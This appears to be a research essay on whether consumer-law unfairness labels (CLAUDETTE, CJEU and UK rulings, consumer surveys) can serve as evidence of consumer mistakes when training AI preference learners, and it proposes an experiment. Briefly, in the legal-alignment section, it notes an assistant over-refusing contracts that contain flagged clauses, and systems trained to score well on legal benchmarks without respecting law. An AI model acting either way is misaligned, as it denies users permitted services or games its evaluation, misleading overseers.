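In a field experiment for *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2014) asked Facebook users what they expected the site's terms to contain. The users judged many of the unread provisions correctly but were too optimistic about a few. If this is typical, people who don't read terms can still have a fair idea of most of what they accept, and their mistakes will be concentrated in a few surprising clauses.

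Ayres and Schwartz propose that sellers should be able to enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only if they disclose it in a standard "warning box". Sellers would have to leave out terms that met or exceeded consumers' expectations. The terms in these boxes would match consumers' mistakes much more closely than the unfairness labels do. A harsh clause that everybody expected would stay out of the box, although a court could still find it unfair.

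Reading a clause may not be enough to inform someone. In a study of arbitration agreements that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers cite, most people did not know whether the contract they had just read contained an arbitration clause. Those who had noticed one did not understand its legal effect.

### What people believe about fine print

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers tested a related error, the belief that everything in a contract is binding. They gave 57 laypeople and 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools a story based on a real American enforcement case. William buys a car on a payment plan called "Frank's No Fee Financing", and the salesperson tells him he will pay no fees. He signs without reading the contract, which imposes a fee of $2.99 on every payment.

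| Statement | Laypeople who agreed | Legally trained people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably require William to pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to require William to pay | 32% | 21% |

Most laypeople thought the result would be unfair but expected a court to impose it anyway. The two groups' views on fairness did not differ significantly.

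In another experiment, with 151 participants, the researchers varied whether the seller had lied and whether the contract disclosed the fee. In a scenario about a mortgage, participants rated how far the borrower was bound to pay, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the contract disclosed the fee, the seller's lie made no significant difference to the average rating, which was 4.76 without the lie and 4.58 with it. When the seller had lied and the contract did not mention the fee, the average was 2.84.

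These experiments cannot test whether informed consumers would refuse unfair clauses, because that is a premise of the stories. William "would not have enrolled" if he had known about the fees. But the results do affect what an observer can conclude from a consumer's later behaviour. Someone who discovers a bad clause and pays without protest may have disliked it from the start and wrongly believe that she has no way out. In that case, a program that interpreted her silence as approval would also be mistaken.

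Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that telling some participants about the laws against deceptive selling weakened but did not eliminate their belief that the written contract is final. In *Fine Print Subservience* (2019), a review of their article, Ben-Shahar doubted that educating consumers would work outside the experiment.

### Harsh terms at a lower price

Economists object to the first premise for a different reason. An informed buyer may accept a harsh clause because it makes the product cheaper. Suppose that excluding a certain kind of claim saves a company €1 per customer, and competition forces the company to cut its price by the same amount. A customer who expects to lose 60 cents from the exclusion gains 40 cents overall and would knowingly accept it, while one who expects to lose €3 would rather pay the extra euro. An unfairness label doesn't include the price cut or the customer's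 expected loss.

The objection covers most unfair clauses only if companies have some reason to avoid clauses that cost customers more than they save the company. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde gave one in 1979, known as the informed minority argument. If enough buyers compare terms, and sellers cannot tell which buyers do, sellers have to offer everyone the terms that informed buyers prefer. People who never read the terms then get good ones too, and are not making a mistake by accepting them.

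The software study is strong evidence against this argument, at least for software. In Schwartz and Wilde's numerical example about prices, a third of buyers had to be informed, but Bakos and colleagues found that at most 0.2% of software buyers were. Bakos and colleagues also estimated the cost to a company of offering one better term, on maintenance and support. Losing every informed buyer would cost the company less than offering that term to all its customers, and this would probably still be true with ten or even a hundred times as many informed buyers.

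Reputation might still restrain sellers, as Bakos and colleagues acknowledge. In a 2006 article that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers discuss, Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner argued that a company with a reputation to protect may treat customers better than the contract requires, so a clause that looks one-sided may be balanced in practice. For example, a gym could enforce a strict no-refund clause against people who invent an illness and waive it for members who are really ill. An informed customer who expected to be treated well might accept the clause, and might even prefer it if it kept the membership fee down.

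Furth-Matzkin and Sommers reply that reputation works only if customers complain, and that fine print discourages them from complaining. They asked 100 people to imagine having signed up for a car payment plan like William's. When the contract disclosed the fee, 73% would simply have paid and 10% mentioned legal action. When the contract did not mention the fee, 15% would have paid and 57% mentioned legal action. Few in either group planned to warn others (10% and 13%).

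The participants only imagined the situation, but people probably overstate how readily they would complain, so real companies may face even less pressure. A more serious limitation is that the seller in the story had lied, whereas an honest gym with a harsh clause might still waive it for a sick member who asked politely. The reply therefore weakens Bebchuk and Posner's argument most for companies with the least reputation to protect, which may also be the ones that rely most on unfair clauses.

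The first premise is most plausible when a clause surprises consumers and harms them more than it benefits the trader, and the trader does not usually waive it. It is much less plausible for a mild clause in a free service, such as Dropbox's right to close accounts that nobody has used for a year.

### What a court decides when it calls a clause unfair

The best support for the second premise is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Mohamed Aziz v Caixa d'Estalvis de Catalunya, Tarragona i Manresa (Catalunyacaixa)* (2013). In July 2007 Mr Aziz borrowed €138,000 against his family home, repayable in 396 monthly instalments. He stopped paying in June 2008. Nobody bid for the house at auction, so under Spanish law it passed to the lender at half its value, and he lost his home in January 2011.

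Three clauses came before the Court. One charged interest of 18.75% a year on late payments, when the Spanish statutory rate was 5%, according to the Court's press release, *Mohamed Aziz v Catalunyacaixa* (2013). Another let the bank demand the whole loan if Aziz missed a payment. The last let the bank certify for itself how much he owed. The first two are much harsher in combination. If the bank called in all €138,000 and applied the default rate to it, the interest would come to about €25,900 a year, compared with €6,900 at the statutory rate.

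The Court left the decision to the Spanish court but explained how to decide whether an imbalance is contrary to good faith. The judge must ask whether a bank that treated its customer fairly could reasonably have expected him to accept the clause if the two of them had negotiated it individually. People who negotiate over a clause know it exists and have some idea of what it does, so the judge is assessing informed consent. A judge who answers no has come close to finding that an informed consumer would refuse the clause.

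The other half of the test compares the clause with the rules that would apply without it, and does not require the consumer to have made a mistake. The default rate would leave a borrower equally far from the statutory position whether or not they had understood it. Farina (2021), in *Unfair Terms and Supplementation of the Contract*, sees the Directive's importance in this concern with the outcome of a contract as well as with how the parties reached it.

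The judge must still consider consent, because a clause has to fail both halves of the test. Comparison with national law is not decisive either, since the Court ruled in 2015, in cases about default interest at two other Spanish banks, that a clause can be unfair even if it meets the criteria in national law (Agence Europe, *Clause may be unfair even if it complies with national law*, 2015). But a judge can easily answer the consent question from the size of the imbalance, since few borrowers would knowingly agree to 18.75% if the law would otherwise give them 5%. That answer may well be right, but it would be based on the clause and the judge's common sense, without any evidence about borrowers.

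A further difficulty is that an imaginary negotiation gives the consumer information and bargaining power that she lacked in reality. A borrower might understand all three clauses and ask the bank to remove them. In a genuine negotiation the bank might agree. If it refuses, and every other bank uses the same clauses, she may sign because she needs somewhere to live. The clauses fail the Court's test because she would not have agreed to them in a genuine negotiation, but she made no mistake, since she understood what she was signing.

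Most labels in the corpora do not come from a judge who considered this question. A German court applying the blacklist does not ask it, and CLAUDETTE's lawyers followed fixed rules for whole categories of clause. Their published rationales almost never mention what a consumer knew. The people who drew up the lists and rules may well have been thinking of clauses that nobody would agree to after reading them. That would explain the ban on excluding liability for negligent injuries, but it is a guess about their reasons. The second premise holds only if the guess is right for every type of clause in the data.

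### From the clause to one person's choice

Under the third premise, a court's finding that no fair-dealing bank could have assumed a borrower's agreement applies to a particular borrower. The premise can be wrong about her because, on UOKiK's reading of the mBank ruling, the clause is still labelled unfair even if the borrower understands it completely.

The premise can still hold despite such cases. The label is evidence of a mistake if it is more common among mistaken acceptances than among deliberate ones, as in the worked Bayesian example.

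Probably few people accept an unfair clause because they know that courts would not enforce it. In the fine-print experiment, 84% of laypeople expected a court to enforce a fee that the seller had denied. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also cite a 1997 study of legally dubious disclaimers of liability, which are closer to Rovio's clause. Those disclaimers made consumers reluctant to bring good claims. Both studies come from American law journals, and neither observed people at the moment of signing, so it remains unknown how many people in Europe accept a clause because they know it is unenforceable.

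The experiments do not help distinguish ignorance from weak bargaining power. To tell them apart, a program would still need evidence about what each consumer knew.

### Mistakes about the price

Even if all three premises held, they would apply only to clauses that someone could have labelled. The Directive exempts clearly worded core terms from review for unfairness, so an overpriced loan and a well-priced one can both lack an unfairness label.

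Many borrowers get prices wrong. Bakos and colleagues cite a 1971 study on the effects of the American Truth in Lending Act, which required lenders to disclose the cost of credit. The share of families who accurately estimated the interest rate on their loans rose from about 14% before the Act to 21% afterwards. Borrowers probably notice the interest rate more than any other term, so their knowledge of less visible charges may well be worse. Some of the wrong estimates were surely harmless, but an error of one percentage point on a loan of €138,000 amounts to €1,380 in the first year.

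Whether a clause is part of the price can itself be disputed. *Caja de Ahorros y Monte de Piedad de Madrid v Ausbanc* (Trstenjak, 2009), an opinion by an adviser to the Court of Justice, describes variable-rate home loans whose rate the bank rounded up to the next quarter of a percentage point at every adjustment. A rate of 4.01% would become 4.25%. If all fractions are equally likely, the rounding adds an eighth of a point on average, or about €170 a year on a loan the size of Mr Aziz's.

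The bank argued that the rounding clause helped to set the price and was therefore exempt from review. Two Spanish courts had ruled against the bank, and Spain had never written the exemption for core terms into its law. In a country with that exemption, a judge who agreed with the bank could not review a plainly worded rounding clause for fairness. Borrowers in both countries would overlook the same clause and pay the same €170, but only the Spanish case would appear in a dataset of unfair terms.

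Another EU law partly fills this gap, and its test does depend on mistakes. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Perenicova v SOS financ* (2012), a lender had misstated the annual percentage rate of a loan. The Court held that this was a misleading commercial practice if it caused, or was likely to cause, the average consumer to take a decision "that he would not have taken otherwise". This is close to the definition of a mistake that a preference learner needs, but it covers only borrowers whom a lender has misled. Someone who misjudges an accurate and clearly stated rate gets no label under either law.

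### Vertrue, a cheaper insurance policy and a parking charge

Vertrue, an American marketing company, sold buying-club memberships by telephone. It promised a free or "risk-free" trial, then charged the full price to the customer's credit card unless she cancelled in time. The charges and the way to cancel were in the fine print. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers report that after more than two decades of this, a court ordered the company to pay nearly $30 million to over 500,000 consumers, or about $60 each. The company had billed their cards without their knowledge, which makes this a very clear case of exploited error.

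Yet the corpora might not capture the mistake. CLAUDETTE has no category for automatic renewal, so its lawyers might not have labelled the renewal clause. The membership fee might also be exempt from the Directive's fairness test as a core term, if it was plainly worded. The best evidence of a mistake is that the contract contradicts what the salesperson promised on the telephone, and a collection of clauses would not include that call.

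Insurance can provide an equally clear case of an accepted trade-off. A driver with an old car compares two policies from the same insurer, one for €300 that covers theft and one for €220 that does not. She reads the exclusion, decides that the car isn't worth stealing, and buys the cheaper policy. The exclusion is an exempt core term, so it gets no unfairness label. That is the right result here, although the same exemption hides many pricing mistakes.

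The parking charge that reached the UK Supreme Court in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Limited v Beavis* (2015) is harder to classify. Barry Beavis had to pay £85 for overstaying in a car park serving a group of shops. The judges applied the *Aziz* test and held by six votes to one that the charge was fair, although the lead judgment accepted that it fell within the grey list (Hyde 2015). They reasoned that the driver could avoid the charge ("All he needed was a watch", as quoted in the Law Gazette) and that it freed spaces for other motorists.

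If Mr Beavis made a mistake, it may have been about when he would return to his car. The terms were clearly identified to drivers, so he could have known about the charge and expected to be back before it applied. Drivers who are overconfident about this would accept a charge that they might reject if they knew how often they would pay it. Neither half of the *Aziz* test directly covers consumers who understand a clause but misjudge their own behaviour.

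The judges disagreed about what drivers would have accepted. According to the lead judgment, "a hypothetical reasonable motorist would have agreed to objectively reasonable terms". The Law Society of Scotland's *£85 private parking charge upheld by Supreme Court* reports that Lord Toulson, dissenting, thought the company had to show that a consumer would have agreed in individual negotiations on level terms, and that it was not reasonable to assume this.

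The lead judgment also relied on how common such charges are. Gatehouse Chambers' *Unfair terms after ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* calls this circular, because it infers that motorists would agree to the charge in free negotiations from their acceptance of it when they have no choice. A preference learner needs the label to be evidence independent of people's behaviour. If the judges based this ruling partly on what motorists already accept, a program that learned from it would count the same behaviour twice.

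## Training on the labels, and the data that is missing

Researchers use unfairness labels to train detectors and to test language models. No published system appears to use the labels, or the consumer rulings behind some of them, as a reward or as evidence of what people want, although such work may exist under another name. Unlike a benchmark, which only measures a model, a reward changes it during training. The model produces an answer, a scoring program rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely.

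*LegalBench* is purely a measuring tool. It tests 20 language models on 162 tasks, including one built on the CLAUDETTE categories. John Nay and Noam Kolt, who helped create it, have both argued elsewhere that developers should use law to shape what AI systems do.

### Law as a source of training signal

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) starts from the problem that nobody can specify in advance how desirable every action would be in every situation, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee everything. The law deals with this partly through broad standards, such as the fiduciary duty to act in another person's best interests, which people can apply to situations nobody anticipated. Nay proposes turning legal data into training signals so that AI systems can apply such standards too.

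His main argument is about legitimacy. Developers could rely on surveys, people's ratings of ethical situations or their own beliefs, but he thinks none of these has an authoritative way to combine many people's preferences. A court can settle a legal question, and until it does, legal experts can give an opinion. He concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on this idea. Some of it aims to make AI systems comply with the law. Other work applies lawyers' methods of interpretation to unclear instructions, or copies legal structures such as an agent's duties to the person she acts for. The resources they want researchers to develop include annotated legal data that would help a system tell whether a proposed action is lawful. The unfair-terms corpora are a small existing example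 of such data.

They argue that public institutions make law more openly than companies write rules for their models, that real disputes have tested legal rules in detail, and that the training target updates when the law changes. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its Claude models, for example, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service, the kind of document that CLAUDETTE's lawyers check for unfair clauses. The revised constitution does not incorporate either document.

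Kolt and colleagues favour the approach but list serious objections to it, several of which apply to unfairness labels:

- Law covers only a small part of what a community values. The exemption for core terms is a large gap of this kind.
- Legislators expect people to enforce their rules only some of the time, so perfect compliance by software could do harm. Every one of the 50 contracts in the first CLAUDETTE corpus contains at least one suspect sentence, and an assistant that refused all such contracts would leave its user without any of the 50 services.
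- Developers may train a system to score well on a legal benchmark without making it respect the law. Traders could do something similar by rewording a clause until a detector no longer flags it.
- AI systems may come to influence the law that is supposed to guide them. If UOKiK's software suggests which clauses to pursue and developers then train new software on the resulting decisions, earlier flags will partly determine later labels.

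Using unfairness labels to infer preferences raises a further difficulty. Nay discusses contracts and standards as ways to align an AI system with the people it serves, and public law as a way to align it with society. An unfairness label records a legal system's view of a clause, so it is much better suited to aligning a system with society. A system can obey the rule against unfair terms without knowing anything about what its user wants.

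### Recognising, warning and discounting

Software that only has to recognise unfair clauses needs the least from the labels. It needs the wording, a verdict, reliable examples of fair clauses and enough of the contract to catch exceptions. It may not need many labels for training, because *LegalBench* points out that a prompted language model can learn a task from a few examples. A lawyer who checks the flagged clauses can also correct mistakes.

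An assistant that warns a consumer about a contract, or turns it down for her, has no lawyer checking its work. Its labels must match her country, the date and the kind of customer she is. The assistant must also consider how much a false alarm would harm her, which depends on whether it only warns her or turns down the contract.

The same label can justify a warning without justifying a refusal. Suppose that 30% of the flags are right, that an unfair clause costs her €2 on average, and that a warning lets her avoid the loss. Each warning then saves her 60 cents on average. If reading it takes 30 seconds, which she values at about 17 cents, the assistant should warn her. If it refuses the contract instead, she still saves 60 cents on average but loses a game worth €5 more to her than its price.

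Kolt and colleagues suggest holding personal assistants to the rules that govern human agents. An assistant would stay within the authority its user had given it, avoid conflicts of interest, and ask her when her instructions were unclear. Under those rules, it should probably ask her before turning down a game because of one clause.

A reward could teach an assistant when to refuse. Nay cites a study in which researchers gave an agent one reward for completing its task and a second from a model that judged whether text conformed to social norms. An unfairness detector could supply the second reward for an assistant that accepts contracts:

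reward = value of the service − price − λ × number of flagged clauses.

With one flagged clause, the assistant accepts the game if λ is €1 but refuses it if λ is €10. The labels do not help to set λ, which should be the amount the user would pay to have the clause removed. That amount will differ between a clause about injuries and one about dormant accounts.

In Europe, the assistant might be most useful long after the purchase. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, so she gains little by refusing a game because its licence excludes liability for injury. The assistant helps her much more if she is injured and it tells her that she can probably sue anyway. To do this, it needs an accurate legal label but does not need to know her preferences.

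A preference learner that uses labels to decide which choices to discount has the most demanding data requirements. Besides accurate labels, it needs estimates of how often clauses are labelled "unfair" when consumers accepted them by mistake and when they accepted them deliberately. To estimate these rates, researchers have to measure what consumers expected, what they would pay to remove a clause, and what they choose once they understand it.

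### Asking customers what they expect

Ayres and Schwartz's proposal in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* would supply the first of these measurements. They call a consumer "term optimistic" if she expects a term to be more favourable than it is. Companies have little reason to correct this optimism, because it brings in customers, but they do have a reason to correct pessimism, which loses them sales.

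The proposal would require any business with more than 500 employees, or more than $20 million in annual retail sales, to regularly ask a representative sample of customers what they thought its contract contained. If significantly more than half were too optimistic about a term, the company would have to put that term in the warning box and obtain separate consent to it. A smaller share could be enough if the mistake was very costly. The US Federal Trade Commission would publish the survey results on a central website.

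That website would amount to a public dataset of consumers' beliefs. It could cover many contracts fairly cheaply because companies use similar wording for clauses such as early repayment penalties. The separate consents would also record what people did after a warning.

Ayres and Schwartz tried the survey on 242 people in New Haven, most of them at Yale, paying each $5 to answer 25 questions about Facebook's terms. In one question, your grandmother sees an ad for a pizza chain with your photo and a message that you like the restaurant. Fifty-four percent knew that Facebook could do this if you had "liked" the chain's page.

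Most of those who had to give a best guess were too optimistic about four terms:

- Posts with the "public" setting are visible to people who are not on Facebook.
- Facebook may share your list of friends with apps even if you have set it to "Only Me".
- Anyone who collects information from other users must get their permission and publish a privacy policy.
- Phone companies may charge for using Facebook's free mobile service.

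None of the four clearly belongs to any of CLAUDETTE's categories. The survey also asked about amendments, and no question about them produced a warning, although CLAUDETTE's lawyers mark every unilateral change clause as potentially unfair. This is the most direct comparison available between what lawyers object to and what surprises consumers, and the two hardly overlap. But the evidence is weak, since the participants were Americans, many had some legal training, and Ayres and Schwartz themselves say the sample is too small and specialised to establish which of Facebook's terms people misjudge.

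Their other examples suggest that surveys could reveal consumer mistakes that unfairness labels miss. In a 1989 survey of 1,484 American adults, most did not know that standard home insurance excluded floods, earthquakes and mudslides. In a later study of adjustable-rate mortgages, 40% of borrowers believed that their interest rate could rise by at most one percentage point at each adjustment, but fewer than 2% of such loans had a limit that low. In Europe, both kinds of clause might be exempt from the fairness test as core terms.

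The Facebook survey also shows why a dataset should separate wrong beliefs from missing ones. Some participants could answer "I have no idea". Including them, and treating that answer as a problem, raised the number of terms needing a warning from five to eleven. (The fifth was apparently the choice of Californian law, for which a wrong answer was neither optimistic nor pessimistic.) Someone with no idea what a contract contains may already suspect the worst, so the clause may not surprise her.

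### Asking readers what a clause means

Consumers who read a clause can also misunderstand it. *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes that courts settle disputes over a contract's meaning by showing the wording to a large representative sample and adopting the meaning that a majority supports. The same method can test which alternative wordings would have made the intended meaning clear.

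Judges can disagree about what a contract means. Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2018), in *How To Interpret A Contract?*, describe a dispute between the Los Angeles transit authority and a contractor in which a California appeal court rejected the lower court's reading and reversed a $93 million judgment. In its summary of the article, also titled *How To Interpret A Contract?*, the consulting firm Analysis Group lists the advantages that Ben-Shahar and colleagues claim for consumer surveys: courts would adopt the meaning that the contract's audience gives it, large samples would make the answer reliable, and judges would no longer have to guess how consumers read.

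A preference learner could use these answers alongside a survey of expectations. Suppose 80% of people who have not seen a subscription contract expect it to end after a year, and 60% still think so after reading its renewal clause. Most of the error would then remain after reading, so a record that a customer opened the terms would be poor evidence that she understood them.

If a court adopted the majority's reading, however, the contract would end after a year, and the 60% who misunderstood what the company meant would be right about the law. A dataset therefore has to record which meaning researchers counted as correct when they scored the answers.

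### What she would pay and what she would choose

Surveys of expectations do not measure how much a clause matters to someone. Ayres and Schwartz used importance ratings as a proxy for the cost of a mistake, but a rating of 4 out of 5 cannot be compared with a discount.

Economists have a method for measuring how much a consumer would pay to remove a clause. After learning what the clause does, she states the most she would pay. The researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she pays that price and gets the contract without the clause. Otherwise she keeps the clause and pays nothing extra. Her best strategy is to answer honestly, because if she overstates her figure she may have to pay more than the removal is worth to her, and if she understates it she may miss a price she would gladly have paid.

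The method works properly only if a company is willing to sell both versions of the contract. Otherwise, the researcher has to ask about hypothetical payments, and people are often more willing to spend hypothetical money than real money.

A simpler measurement is to offer a person the contract with and without the clause, each at a fixed price, and record her choice. These choices also help check the amounts people say they would pay. Someone who says she would pay €7 to remove a clause should choose the version without it if that version costs €4 more. If many people choose the version with the clause instead, their stated amounts are unreliable.

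A useful dataset would have one row for each person and clause. The values in this example are invented.

| Field | Example | In the existing corpora? |
|---|---|---|
| Clause, with the rest of the contract | A one-year fitness app subscription renews unless the customer cancels 60 days before it ends | Often |
| Country, date and type of customer | Portugal, March 2026, consumer | Partly |
| Label and its source | Potentially unfair, from a lawyer | Usually |
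| Expected cost if the company applies the clause | €10, from a 25% chance of losing €40 | No |
| What she expected | The subscription ends after a year | No |
| What she understood after an explanation | Both the renewal and the deadline | No |
| Extra price without the clause | €4 | No |
| Most she would pay to remove it | €7 | No |
| Her informed choice | The contract without the clause | No |

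Researchers would have to estimate the expected cost without using her answers. Refund orders and complaints could provide rough figures for some clauses, such as those on termination fees.

### A test of whether the labels help

The test proposed here is new, and nobody has run it. It would measure whether unfairness labels help a program predict informed refusal of clauses it has not seen before better than it could from the clauses' expected cost alone. "Refusal" means choosing the same service without the clause at a higher price.

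Expected cost is the right baseline for testing the labels because a program could estimate it without any legal data. If consumers refuse unfair clauses only because those clauses are expensive, the labels add nothing to the cost estimate.

1. Collect clauses that lawyers or courts have labelled fair and unfair, with similar expected costs in the two groups.
2. Ask people what they expect a contract to contain, and let them accept it in the usual way.
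3. Explain one clause to each person, check that she understands it, and offer her the contract without it.
4. Train one program to predict refusals from the expected cost and the extra price. Train a second on the same information plus the label.
5. Compare their predictions for clauses from companies that neither program has seen.

The explanation should leave out the label, since people might refuse a clause just because a lawyer disapproves of it. What to say about enforceability is harder to decide, because Europeans who know that an unfair term does not bind them have less reason to pay for its removal. Researchers could tell half the participants only what happens if the company applies the clause, and tell the other half how a court would probably treat it. They should also vary whether participants hear about the price or the possible harm first.

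Suppose people refuse 60% of clauses that cost them €10 on average and €4 to remove. If the rate is the same for fair and unfair clauses, the label doesn't help predict refusals. If people refuse 75% of unfair clauses and 45% of an equal number of fair ones, the label would reduce log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, from 0.67 to 0.63. The gain is modest despite the seemingly large difference in rates because many individual choices would remain hard to predict.

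The number of clauses matters more than the number of participants, because two thousand answers about 40 clauses still cover only 40 labels. If there are 20 clauses with each label, and refusal rates vary between clauses with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the label, the difference in average refusal rate between the two groups would have a standard error of about 5 points. A difference of 30 points would be clear, but one of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

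The proposal would gain support if adding the label reduced the error on new clauses and helped predict which people would both expect a better term and refuse the real one, since those are the people whose acceptance was a mistake. The result would be more convincing if it held whether participants heard about the price or the harm first.

If the label did not reduce the error, a preference learner would do better to estimate costs and ignore the legal verdict. It would also count against the proposal if the label predicted refusals mainly among people who had knowingly accepted the clause for lack of an alternative, since they had made no mistake.
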